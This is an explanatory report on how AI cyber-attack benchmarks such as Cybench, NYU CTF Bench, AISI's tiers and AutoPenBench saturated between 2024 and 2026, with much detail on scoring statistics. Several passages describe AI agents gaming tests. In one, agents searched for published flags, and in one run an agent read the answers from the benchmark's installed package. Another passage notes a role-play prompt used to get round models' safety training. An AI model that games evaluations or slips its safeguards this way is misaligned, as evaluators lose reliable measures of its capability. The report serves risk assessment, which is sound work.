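# Harder cyber benchmarks for AI after capture-the-flag suites saturated, 2024 to 2026

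## How capture-the-flag tests work and when a benchmark is saturated

Capture the flag (CTF) is a type of hacking contest. The organisers prepare software, a file or a server with a weakness in it, and hide a string of characters, the flag, that players are meant to reach only by finding and using the weakness. The contests date back to the DEF CON hacker convention of 1993, and computer security teachers have long used them for training. Since 2023 researchers have given the same puzzles to AI models, because developers and governments want to know how well a model can attack computer systems on its own. Early models solved few of them. Between 2024 and 2026 the strongest models came to solve nearly all the tasks in the public suites, and evaluators moved on to harder material: whole machines to break into, published vulnerabilities in real software, bug-bounty tasks with a price attached,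 live competitions, simulated networks, and hardened targets with no planted weakness.

*NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) describes two main capture-the-flag formats. In the jeopardy format, each puzzle is independent and has its own flag. In attack-defence contests, each team runs vulnerable services and defends them while attacking the other teams' services. The public AI suites adopted the jeopardy format, which needs no opponent.

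### From the description to the flag

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) walks through one task, MOTP (for "multiple one-time password"). The model gets a one-line goal of capturing the flag on a server at a given address, and a folder with the source code of a login page. The server runs the same code but holds the real flag, while the local copy holds a dummy. One file reveals the username and password, and another checks the one-time passwords with a faulty comparison. The model has to notice both flaws, send the server a request that exploits them, read the flag in the reply and submit it. A small program compares the submission with the answer key and gives a score of 1 or 0.

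A CTF score depends on the harness and the token budget as well as the model. A language model only produces text, so it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. In Cybench, the model writes a command, the harness runs it on a Linux system stocked with security tools, and the model sees the output before its next turn. Zhang and colleagues allowed 15 such rounds and kept only the last three in the model's memory. They also set a token budget, which limited the model to reading 6,000 tokens (fragments of words) and writing 2,000. OpenAI's o1-preview often returned an empty answer under the output limit, so they raised it to 32,768 tokens for that model.

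The puzzles fall into standard categories. A web task is a site with a flaw that exposes protected data. A cryptography task is a message encrypted with a flawed scheme. In reverse engineering, the player gets a compiled program without its source code and works out what it does. Binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", means using a memory error in a running program to take control of it. Forensics tasks consist of damaged files or recordings of network traffic that contain hidden information, and a miscellaneous category covers the rest. Of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, 52 are cryptography, 51 reverse engineering, 19 web and 15 forensics. This mix probably reflects what contest authors enjoy writing more than how break-ins happen.

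This format suits evaluators because checking a flag needs no human judge, and containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, let every attempt start from the same state. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a solution script for each task and run the scripts automatically to confirm that every task can be solved. The contests provide a human measure of difficulty as well, the first solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. In Cybench it ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes, and at launch it predicted the models' results well. Without hints, no model solved a task that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes. First solve time is a better measure than the points in NYU CTF Bench, which the puzzle writers assigned by judgement before anyone had played. But it reflects the fastest of many teams rather than a typical professional, and Zhang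 and colleagues warn that times from different competitions are hard to compare.

The automatic check can also be used for training. Shao and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model can attempt a challenge repeatedly, with success as the training signal. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers and found that CTF platforms were being used for training as well as testing. This complicates using the same kind of puzzle to evaluate models.

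The three public suites that matter for this history differ in difficulty. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, 100 tasks from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. Zhang and colleagues report that its authors took an average of 3.5 minutes per task. NYU CTF Bench has 200 university-level tasks from the 2017 to 2023 editions of New York University's annual CSAW contests. Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level competitions held from 2022 to 2024. The best model at its launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 17.5% of them without hints, and later models solved far more.

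### Repeated attempts and sampling error

An AI agent may solve a task once and fail it the next time under identical settings. Evaluators therefore report pass@k, the chance that a model solves a task at least once in k attempts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the usual estimate. Run the task n times, count the c successes, and compute

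pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain nothing but failures. Take 3 successes in 10 runs. Then pass@1 is 30%. For pass@5 there are 252 ways to pick five runs out of ten, 21 of those groups contain only failures, and 1 − 21/252 is about 92%. The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.7⁵, gives 83%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The score for a whole suite is the average over its tasks.

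The same model can score 30% or 92% depending on k, the number of attempts allowed per task, so comparing one team's pass@1 with another's pass@10 can show progress where there is none. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on 85 InterCode-CTF tasks. With a simple harness, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks when allowed one attempt at each and 53 when allowed up to ten. GPT-4o solved 26 and 43, respectively.

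The harness mattered even more. Turtayev and colleagues installed the tools that the model kept trying to use, had it write out its reasoning before each command, gave it 30 turns and added a planning step. With up to five attempts per task, the improved agent solved 81 of 85 tasks. In that run o1-preview wrote the plans, but the agent still solved 79 when GPT-4o did the planning too. GPT-4o had therefore gone from 26 tasks to 79 with no change to the model itself, so the earlier score was far below its limit. Other low scores from plain harnesses may also understate what a model can do.

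Scores are also less precise when a suite has few tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the tasks in a suite as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool of similar ones. For tasks that a model either passes or fails, the standard error of a score s on n tasks is √(s(1−s)/n). This is about 5 percentage points for a score of 90% on 35 tasks, and about 1 point for a score of 83% on the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a later benchmark of real bugs. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the true rate for the 35-task suite could be anywhere from about 80% to 100%. If another model scores 80% on the same 35 tasks, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points when the scores are treated as independent samples, so the 10-point gap is weak evidence that the first model is better. Miller recommends comparing models task by task instead, which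 reduces the error when the models tend to pass and fail the same tasks.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent draws. That is doubtful in cyber suites, because all of NYU CTF Bench comes from one series of contests, and several bugs in a benchmark may come from the same piece of software. On a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled once he allowed for the grouping. The figures of 5 points and 1 point are therefore best read as lower bounds for cyber tasks.

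The formula also fails for high scores on small suites. If a model solves 35 out of 35 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model's true success rate is exactly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found by simulation that intervals calculated this way are too narrow on small test sets. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that works properly for scores near 0% or 100%. By Wilson's formula, a perfect score on 35 tasks is compatible with a true rate as low as 90%, and a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 76% to 96%. Few leaderboards report any of this uncertainty. *evalci* (2026) re-analysed one public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant.

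### When a benchmark is saturated

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to its practical ceiling that it no longer separates the strongest models. The practical ceiling is the highest score that broken tasks and grading errors allow, and it may be well below 100%. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for saturation: the top models are statistically alike, and they are close to the ceiling. If only the first holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, and a better generation of models may separate the scores again. Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) use the term less carefully in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*. They report "saturation" on tests of security knowledge at 70% success, which fits the definition only if the ceiling is near 70%.

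Akhtar and colleagues also built an index from the gap between the first and fifth model, divided by the expected noise, and rated 29 of 60 language benchmarks as highly saturated. That count needs some care because they take the best observed score as the ceiling. The index therefore measures only how close the top models' scores are, and it can be high even when all of those models do badly. In the noise term, they also use the square root of the number of tasks instead of the number itself. On a suite of 40 tasks, with the leader at 90% and the fifth model at 80%, the index is about 0.78, above their cut-off of 0.7; with the true number of tasks it would be about 0.2. Their finding that larger test sets saturate less is partly a result of the formula, since a larger set lowers the expected noise. More surprisingly, private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, though only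 four of the 60 were private.

Four signs suggest that a suite is no longer useful: scores are near the ceiling, gaps between models are shrinking, the remaining failures come from broken tasks, and scores are inflated because solutions or closely related material were in the training data (contamination).

Broken tasks make benchmark scores harder to interpret. Turtayev and colleagues excluded 15 of InterCode-CTF's 100 tasks before they began: twelve relied on internet resources that no longer existed, two required the model to look at images, and one had an incorrect stored flag because the website had changed. They solved 81 of the remaining 85, so only four of the 19 unsolved tasks were failures at hacking. They compared their 95% with an earlier agent's 72%, but the earlier figure was out of all 100 tasks. If the same 15 were also out of reach for that agent, it had solved about 85%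 of the tasks it could have solved. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) removed only 10 erroneous tasks from the same suite, so the denominator also varies between papers. Manual checks at the outset can miss faults. Shao and colleagues had verified every task in NYU CTF Bench by hand, but Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, still found 26 with faults such as missing files.

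Contamination is harder to measure. Turtayev and colleagues told their agent to submit flags without solving anything, and it got nine right, though seven of those looked easy to guess. It also sometimes submitted the flag of a different task, which is hard to explain unless the model had seen some of the material. Lee and colleagues compared three models on NYU CTF Bench and on five contests that were still running, so no solutions were online yet. The average success rate was 14.4% on the old tasks and 6.3% on the live ones. They concede that they can't separate contamination from difficulty, although difficulty ratings from the contest calendar CTFtime were broadly comparable. In another test they told the agents to use no prior knowledge of the tasks, and successes fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. I'd put little weight on that drop, because it is only about 1.6 standard errors, treating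 the runs as independent, and the instruction may have made the agents worse in other ways.

Their clearest evidence concerns a related problem, agents looking up answers during the test. An agent with web search solved 24% of NYU CTF Bench, compared with 13% for the same agent without it, and the logs showed 71 attempts to fetch a published flag or solution. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained every flag, and read the answer from it.

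None of these scores is near a ceiling. Contamination is a reason to distrust a score, but it doesn't show that a benchmark is saturated, and it can happen long before saturation. Saturation also depends on which models are being compared. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (September 2026) still used InterCode-CTF nearly two years after Turtayev and colleagues had declared it saturated, because the paper was about small models that run on local hardware.

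### The ladder of realism

The tests that came after the CTF suites fall roughly into levels of increasing difficulty. The lowest level is an isolated puzzle. The next is a single vulnerable machine, where the attacker has to find out what is running before choosing how to break in.

The third rung uses real bugs in real software. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. An N-day is an already disclosed vulnerability, and a zero-day is one the software's maintainers don't yet know about. Tests on this rung usually require a proof of concept, which is an input that triggers the bug, for example by crashing the program. The fourth rung requires a working exploit, which is an attack that uses the bug to achieve something, such as running the attacker's own code. Many bugs that crash a program are very hard to exploit in this way.

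The fifth level is the cyber range, a simulated network of several machines where the attacker must combine many steps. At the last level, the target also has defenses, such as a firewall, monitoring or just up-to-date software. A survey by He and colleagues includes benchmarks of nearly all these kinds, and they conclude that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what agents can do in the real world.

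More realistic tasks are not necessarily harder. Zhang and colleagues deliberately included CTF tasks built around real CVEs, and a puzzle that held up the best human teams for a day may well be harder than a machine with one well-known vulnerability. But evaluators know less about the most realistic targets. The builders of a CTF task plant a flaw in it, so unless the task is broken, a solution exists and a model that fails has missed it. On a hardened target with no planted flaw, a model that finds nothing may have missed a weakness, or there may have been none to find.

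## The signs that public capture-the-flag suites had stopped informing

Cybench was the hardest of the three public suites, so evaluators watched it most closely. Anthropic ran it on its successive Claude models and published the results in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that AI companies release alongside a model. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, scored 0.89. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to vetted partners in April 2026, scored 1.00, meaning it solved every task on every attempt. Both scores come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, according to *Section 3*, a summary of the card's cyber chapter. Anthropic concluded in the card that Cybench was no longer informative enough about the strongest models.

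### Cybench at its ceiling

Claude Opus 4.6 was released between those two models, and secondary accounts disagree on whether its near-perfect score refers to single attempts or to 30 attempts per task. In its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported an average pass@1 of 0.93 and said the model solved every task at least once when given 30 trials. Anthropic declared the suite saturated at that point, two months before Mythos Preview.

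Scores for the same model also changed from card to card. Anthropic first published 0.82 for Opus 4.5, and the 0.89 came later. It did not run all 40 tasks for any of the three cards, and it attributed the omissions to infrastructure problems and, in the two earlier cards, also to lack of time.

| System card | Tasks run | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39 of 40 | 0.82 | – | – |
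| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 of 40 | 0.79 | 0.93 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 35 of 40 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Dropping tasks can't fully explain the rise in the last row. Even if Opus 4.5 had failed two of the 37 tasks on every attempt and Anthropic had then removed those two, its score would have risen from 0.79 to only about 0.84, not 0.89. Anthropic must also have added previously skipped tasks or changed something in the setup. The same model gained 10 points between two cards, while the gap between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the last row is 11 points. When the choice of tasks and settings changes a score about as much as a new model does, the benchmark is a poor guide to the difference between models.

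Mythos Preview's perfect score covers only 35 of Cybench's 40 tasks. If it had failed the other five, it would have scored 87.5% on the full suite. That is unlikely, since Opus 4.6 had solved each of the 37 tasks in its own run at least once, but "100% on Cybench" slightly overstates the evidence.

Opus 4.6 had saturated Cybench, but it still failed some harder jeopardy-style tasks. Anthropic also tests models on challenges that it developed with outside experts and intended to be much harder than public ones. It combines these with the Cybench tasks and reports results by category, counting a task as solved if the model succeeds in any of 30 attempts. Opus 4.6 solved all 13 web challenges, all six in reverse engineering and all five on small networks, but it missed two of 18 in cryptography and two of seven in binary exploitation. Since it had solved every Cybench task, the four failures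 must all be among the harder challenges.

Anthropic made the broader claim that Mythos Preview saturated nearly all existing cyber benchmarks. Anthropic was describing its own product, and other results in the same chapter count against the claim. Mythos Preview scored 0.83 on CyberGym, which uses real bugs, compared with 0.67 for Opus 4.6. Outside testers also found that it could not complete a simulated industrial network or find new exploits in a properly configured and patched sandbox. The claim holds for Cybench, but whether it holds for cyber evaluation as a whole depends on which tests are counted.

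Anthropic then stopped reporting Cybench results, at least for its leading models. The five cyber evaluations it reported when it released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 did not include Cybench.

### OpenAI's internal set

OpenAI's results rose even faster. The company reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on its CTF challenges in August 2025 and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, scored 76% that November.

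The later name of this test, "Capture the Flag (Internal)", is a little misleading, because OpenAI selected the challenges from publicly available ones with a working environment, according to its April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5. An in-house expert sorted them into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. Solutions at the upper two levels had to chain at least two steps of exploitation and require more than copying a textbook example. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI had stopped reporting the two easier levels. The puzzles' solutions may well be public too, so the set shares the contamination risk of Cybench and NYU CTF Bench. Outsiders also can't rerun the test to check the scores, because OpenAI's selection is internal.

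OpenAI also used a generous measure. It ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. Under the standard estimate, a model that solves a task just once in 16 runs gets

pass@12 = 1 − C(15, 12) / C(16, 12) = 1 − 455/1820 = 75%

for that task, and two successes in 16 runs give 95%. A model could therefore come close to the maximum on this set while failing seven attempts out of eight. If OpenAI scored its earlier models in the same way, the jump from 27% to 76% may partly show tasks going from "never solved" to "solved once or twice". That is still real progress, since an attacker can often try again, but it is different from solving three-quarters of the tasks at the first attempt.

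OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 had saturated the set, so the company did not run the more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro on it. In the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI formally retired both the set and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of known flaws in web applications, citing saturation.

OpenAI probably had another reason, which was that it needed to answer a harder question. Under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that ties safeguards to levels of risk, it had used the two retired tests to judge whether a model had reached "High" cyber capability. It was already treating GPT-5.5 as High. For Astra, it had to decide whether the model was "Critical", which means, among other things, that it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened real-world systems without human help. Solving a puzzle with a planted flaw, however hard, can't show that. GPT-5.5, for example, saturated the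 professional CTFs but produced no working exploit of critical severity against widely used hardened software in the same round of tests.

OpenAI gave up its old collection of puzzles but kept the flag, a hidden string, as a convenient way to check an answer. One of the replacements, Sandbox Bench, consists of 22 CTF-style challenges in which the model proves its success by recovering a protected flag. In the new challenges, nearly all the flaws are zero-days in software similar to what OpenAI uses internally.

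Another replacement, SRE-Bench, shows that keeping tasks private does not keep them hard. It covers reverse engineering, one of the traditional CTF categories. Its 262 compiled programs derive from 19 that its developers wrote privately so that no solution could be in any model's training data. A model has to meet six objectives to solve a task. In the first system card in which OpenAI used the benchmark, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks when given four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The benchmark separated those two models well but left almost no room to measure improvement in the next one.

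### The AI Security Institute's four tiers

Developers have reasons to say their models have outgrown every test, so results from an outside evaluator carry more weight. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has tested the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's suite has 95 narrow tasks in four tiers of difficulty. AISI calls the tiers technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert.

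The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) that no model could complete an expert task before April 2025. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at these tasks. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the two upper tiers and 2.5 million on the two lower ones. Cybench's original limits in 2024 added up to about 120,000 tokens per attempt, so some of the progress since then comes from letting models work for much longer.

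GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports expert-task scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, the latter a few points below the 73% that AISI had published earlier. Models had been fully solving the basic tasks since February 2026.

The gap between 71.4% and 68.6% is too small to be meaningful. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 includes one set of AISI's expert-tier results with error margins. With five attempts per task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the tasks, plus or minus 12.9 points, and its predecessor GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, plus or minus 19.8. These figures fit a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15, so one task would be worth almost 5 points. The same card reports that GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% on single attempts, second among all the models AISI had tested, so the order of the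 top two depends on which set of results one reads. AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on narrow tasks, but with a lead within the margin of error. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) left out the margin and reported that GPT-5.5 had outperformed Mythos on a range of CTF tasks.

AISI's expert tier fit Akhtar and colleagues' proposed definition of "stagnated" in spring 2026 when scored on one attempt per task. The best models were statistically indistinguishable, but at around 70% they still had room to improve. The tier was closer to saturation when scored on five attempts per task, with GPT-5.5 leaving only two tasks unsolved.

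Scores near the ceiling made it hard to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives two reasons why people believed GPT-5.5 had caught up. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. People also compared GPT-5.5 with the April version, which Epoch AI considers much better at developing exploits, but many of the benchmarks they used were too close to saturated to show the difference. AISI's near-tie on expert tasks involved an early version, so it may have been genuine, but a saturated suite could not have shown whether it was.

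### Published solutions and live contests

A second weakness of public CTF suites, unrelated to how strong the models are, is that agents can look up the solutions players publish after a contest. In *CTFusion*, Lee and colleagues found 71 attempts to do this in the logs of a web-searching agent on NYU CTF Bench. The agent searched directly for the flag in 63 of them and for a write-up, a player's explanation of how to solve the task, in the other eight. More than a fifth of the tasks from each of 2017 and 2018 showed clear evidence of this behavior, and Lee and colleagues describe the rates for other years as similarly notable.

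Switching off the internet is only a partial fix, because the answers may still be in the agent's training data. It also creates a new problem. Human players routinely and legitimately search the web to learn about a type of weakness or read a tool's documentation, so an agent without search has a handicap that a real attacker would not have. Lee and colleagues used live contests to avoid both problems.

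This creates a difficulty because the contest also has human players. If each agent had its own team account, the agents would crowd the scoreboard and distort the rankings. If they all shared one account, a challenge solved by one agent would show as solved to the others, who would lose the chance to try it. CTFusion places a relay between the agents and the contest, where they all appear as one team. The agents read the challenges and download the files through a common interface, then send their answers to the relay. The relay keeps a separate record for each agent, so a challenge that one has solved still looks open to the rest. It forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge to the contest and checks later answers against that flag itself.

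Lee and colleagues picked their five contests from the 192 that CTFtime listed for January to August 2025. The contests had to run on CTFd, a common hosting platform, and allow programs to connect. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two harnesses, with three attempts per task and a limit of about $3 per attempt. The overall score was 14.4% on the old tasks in NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% on the live ones. Each model and each harness scored between 2.2 and 2.4 times as high on NYU CTF Bench as in the live contests.

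The gap is a factor of about 2.3 for all three models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the models had different training data, with cut-off dates from April 2024 to early 2025, and if memorised solutions were the main cause, some models might be expected to benefit much more than others. Harder live tasks could also produce a uniform gap. CTFtime's ratings are only weak evidence that the live tasks were not harder, because they apply to whole contests.

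The models ranked in the same order on old and live tasks, with GPT-4.1 first, Gemini 2.5 Flash second and Claude 3.5 Sonnet third. If that held in general, a contaminated suite would inflate scores but still show which model is better, which is often what an evaluator wants to know. The evidence is thin, however, because a handful of different outcomes would have changed the order. The published percentages fit a total of 176 live tasks, and on that basis the three models solved about 26, 22 and 18 in 352 tries each.

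Live contests also have limits as a benchmark. A contest lasts a few days, and Lee and colleagues could not repeat their runs often enough to calculate reliable error margins. Next year's contest will have different tasks, so a higher score could come from a better model or an easier contest. Lee and colleagues still recommend live contests as the main test and static suites as a secondary one. The three models they tested were well behind the frontier by 2026, so the results don't show whether live CTFs would challenge a model like Mythos Preview.

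### Are jeopardy CTFs obsolete?

One argument for calling the capture-the-flag format obsolete is that the existing puzzles are now too easy for the strongest models. This is well supported for Cybench and, according to OpenAI, for OpenAI's professional set, but it is less clear for AISI's expert tier or Anthropic's own challenges. People could also respond by writing harder puzzles.

The other part of the argument is that harder puzzles would not help, because the format tests the wrong thing. AISI makes this argument about its own suite. Even expert CTFs test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack requires chaining dozens of steps across many machines, which takes human experts hours, days or weeks. Most jeopardy tasks also have no defender who might notice the intrusion. GPT-5.5 failed against hardened software after it had saturated the professional CTFs, which supports this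 part of the argument better than any high score does.

The strongest reason to keep CTFs is that failure on them is more informative than success. Anthropic says it tests binary exploitation because a model without this basic skill is unlikely to carry out attacks on its own or give experts meaningful help. A low score therefore helps to rule out danger, provided the harness brings out what the model can do. Evaluators need other evidence to judge how dangerous a high-scoring model is. The public suites no longer help frontier developers rule out danger, but they still serve that purpose for smaller models, such as those that researchers were still testing on InterCode-CTF in September 2026. Cybench still had plenty of room for improvement as recently as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model near the frontier that scored 0.60.

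CTFs are also inexpensive to run, and evaluators can control them tightly. A suite with known solutions works as a regression check, a test that evaluators rerun to see whether a change has broken something. If a model that used to solve all of Cybench now solves 80%, the likely causes are a fault in the harness or new safety training that makes the model refuse. On a hardened target where most attempts fail, either problem could go unnoticed for a long time. Saturation is an advantage for this use, which needs a suite that the model nearly always passes.

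Evaluators can get more information from an old suite by limiting how many tokens a model can use. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task, which AISI uses when it estimates time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. The cap understates what the models can do, but AISI accepts this so that it can compare old and new models. Without the cap, success rates are too high for it to calculate a horizon. The method still has a limit, because even under the cap Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks on every attempt, and each of those would take an expert eight hours or more.

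Models with the same success rate can differ in cost, and a table of pass rates near 100% would not show the difference. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, estimated that Astra's cost per successful solution across its benchmarks was about a third of GPT-5.6 Sol's, assuming the same price per token. That matters for judging risk because more people can afford to repeat a cheaper attack.

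Models also have not mastered every isolated skill. Each of Irregular's "atomic challenges" tests one skill, much as a jeopardy task does. GPT-5.5 averaged 98% on simulated network attacks and 92% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and Astra averaged 100% on both. But on evasion, or avoiding detection, GPT-5.5 averaged 54% and Astra 52%.

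## Penetration tests on single vulnerable machines

A penetration test is an attack that a system's owner has authorised in order to find the system's weaknesses. On a single machine, the tester scans the network to find the machine and the services it runs, such as a website or a remote login. The tester then exploits a flaw in a service that looks weak to gain a foothold, usually the rights of an ordinary user, and finally raises those rights to the administrator's (called "root" on Linux). The description of a jeopardy puzzle gives the player a category and a file or address that contains the flaw, but a penetration tester isn't told which service is vulnerable and can spend hours on the wrong one.

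AI agents often fail at this search even when they know the individual techniques. For *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) read 200 failed attempts by five agents. In 42% of them, the agent lacked a tool, used one wrongly or misread its output. In the other 58%, it had what it needed but forgot a password it had found earlier, stuck with one approach for too long, or kept scanning and never attacked. Better tools resolved 68% of the failures on web tasks of one to three steps, but only 21% on a five-machine network where attacks took five to ten steps.

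### AutoPenBench

*AutoPenBench* (Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues, 2024) contains 33 penetration-testing tasks. In each, the agent works from a container with standard hacking tools and attacks at least one other, vulnerable container on a virtual network. The agent still has to recover a flag.

Twenty-two of the tasks are synthetic and resemble exercises from a university security course: five on access control, seven on web security, six on networks and four on cryptography. Their shortest known solutions take 3 to 16 commands. The other 11 tasks use real CVEs from 2014 to 2024, including Heartbleed and Log4j, and take 9 to 19 commands. Gioacchini and colleagues chose only CVEs that already had an exploit in Metasploit, a public library of attack programs. The real-world tasks therefore test whether an agent can recognise the software and set up an existing attack, which is much easier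 than writing one. The instructions don't name the flaw, but in the simplest task they give the network to scan, the username to log in with and the folder that holds the flag.

Working alone, GPT-4o solved 7 of the 33 tasks (21%), six synthetic and one CVE. It found all 11 machines in the CVE tasks, but the percentages Gioacchini and colleagues give for each stage imply that it identified the vulnerable application on only six. It tended to accept the scanner's description of a service without looking closer. It then picked the right exploit for five of the six applications, but misconfigured two of those exploits.

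With human help, the same model solved 21 tasks (64%), of which 13 were synthetic and 8 were CVEs. A person split the goal into sub-tasks and chose each one after reading the agent's report on the previous one. This help could be substantial, and in one example the person told the agent that it had misused a particular flaw and should correct this. The 64% therefore measures the combined performance of a person and a model. Some of the gain may have come from the harness rather than the person, because it also cleared the agent's memory after each sub-task, which kept old output from distracting it.

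A single run per task also makes these scores noisy. Gioacchini and colleagues ran one of the failed access-control tasks ten more times, and the agent exploited the flaw in 40% of the runs. Refusals lowered some scores too. The prompt used role-play to get around the models' safety training, but o1-preview failed the easiest task all five times, mostly because it resisted the prompt. Those failures are therefore weak evidence about whether it could do the task.

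### Partial credit for milestones

AutoPenBench also measures how far a failed agent got. Gioacchini and colleagues split each task into milestones, such as finding the machine or becoming root, and calculate

progress rate = milestones reached / milestones in the task

GPT-4o checks the run's log for one milestone at a time, and a person can correct its mistakes. The milestones are grouped into stages, which show where an agent stopped.

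Take an invented machine that runs a website with a known flaw, and three invented agents that all fail to capture the flag.

| Milestone | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the machine | yes | yes | yes |
| 2. List its services | yes | yes | yes |
| 3. Identify the web application | no | yes | yes |
| 4. Find the flaw in it | no | yes | yes |
| 5. Gain a foothold | no | yes | yes |
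| 6. Find a way to raise privileges | no | no | yes |
| 7. Become root | no | no | yes |
| 8. Submit the correct flag | no | no | no |
| **Progress rate** | **25%** | **63%** | **88%** |

A pass-or-fail score gives zero to an agent that never gets past scanning, an agent that breaks in but gets stuck as an ordinary user, and an agent that takes over the whole machine but miscopies the flag. The third agent is clearly the most dangerous, and it might succeed with a slightly better model or harness. GPT-4o made a similar mistake in AutoPenBench when it recovered an encryption key that was also the flag but left off the last two characters.

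The measure also separated real models. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash both failed the easiest task in all five attempts, but GPT-4o-mini averaged 55% progress and Gemini 5%. GPT-4o-mini's runs ended because it wrote its commands in the wrong format, which a more forgiving harness might fix. *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) used milestones to compare three coding agents. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 did well through the seventh milestone and sometimes got further, while Codex with o4-mini and Gemini Code Assist with Gemini 2.5 Pro did not get past basic scanning and listing of services. Each agent used a different model and harness, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

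Partial credit also has problems. Every milestone counts the same, so agent A gets 25% for two scans that any agent can run. An agent that guessed an administrator's password could skip milestones 3 and 4 and capture the flag, but its progress rate would be only 75%. Gioacchini and colleagues worded the milestones loosely to allow for different methods, but this only partly solves the problem.

Their averages are also easy to misread because they cover only the failed tasks. With human help, the agent solved four of the five access-control tasks instead of one, yet its average progress on failed tasks fell from 49% to 44% because the new average covered only the one task it still failed.

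### Machines from VulnHub and Hack The Box

Security trainees practise on ready-made vulnerable machines, mainly from VulnHub, which offers them as free downloads, and Hack The Box, a training site that rates them from easy to insane. In *PentestGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark from 13 of these machines: seven easy, four medium and two hard. They divided the published solutions into 182 sub-tasks, and three certified penetration testers checked the division by attempting the machines independently.

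The 2023 models could not run commands in this setup, so a human expert typed whatever the model suggested, even when it was plainly wrong. GPT-4 took over five of the 13 machines and completed 95 sub-tasks. Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, took over two machines and GPT-3.5 took over one. No model succeeded on a hard machine. Hard machines often have decoy services, which players call rabbit holes, that look vulnerable but can't be exploited. The models failed most often because they lost track of earlier findings.

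By 2026, scores on the same machines were much higher. In their later paper, Deng and colleagues tested five existing agents with GPT-4o, and each took over four to six of the 13 machines. Their new agent, PentestGPT v2, took over 12 with either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, without a human typing its commands. It estimates how promising each line of attack is, drops the poor ones and keeps its findings in a separate database. On one machine, the original PentestGPT had obtained some encrypted passwords and tried 47 times to crack them. The new version gave up on cracking them and found another way in.

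The harness accounts for a large part of the improvement. With a plain command line and simple prompts, GPT-5.2 took over eight machines. Better tools raised this to nine, adding the planning method raised it to 11, and adding the database raised it to 12. A typical attempt with the full system took 42 minutes and cost $4.20.

This benchmark is effectively saturated when agents use the best harness. The two leading models tie at 12 of the 13 machines, and the remaining one requires an attack on a custom protocol with no public documentation. The set is also too small to measure success rates precisely, since the 95% Wilson interval for 12 out of 13 runs from 67% to 99%.

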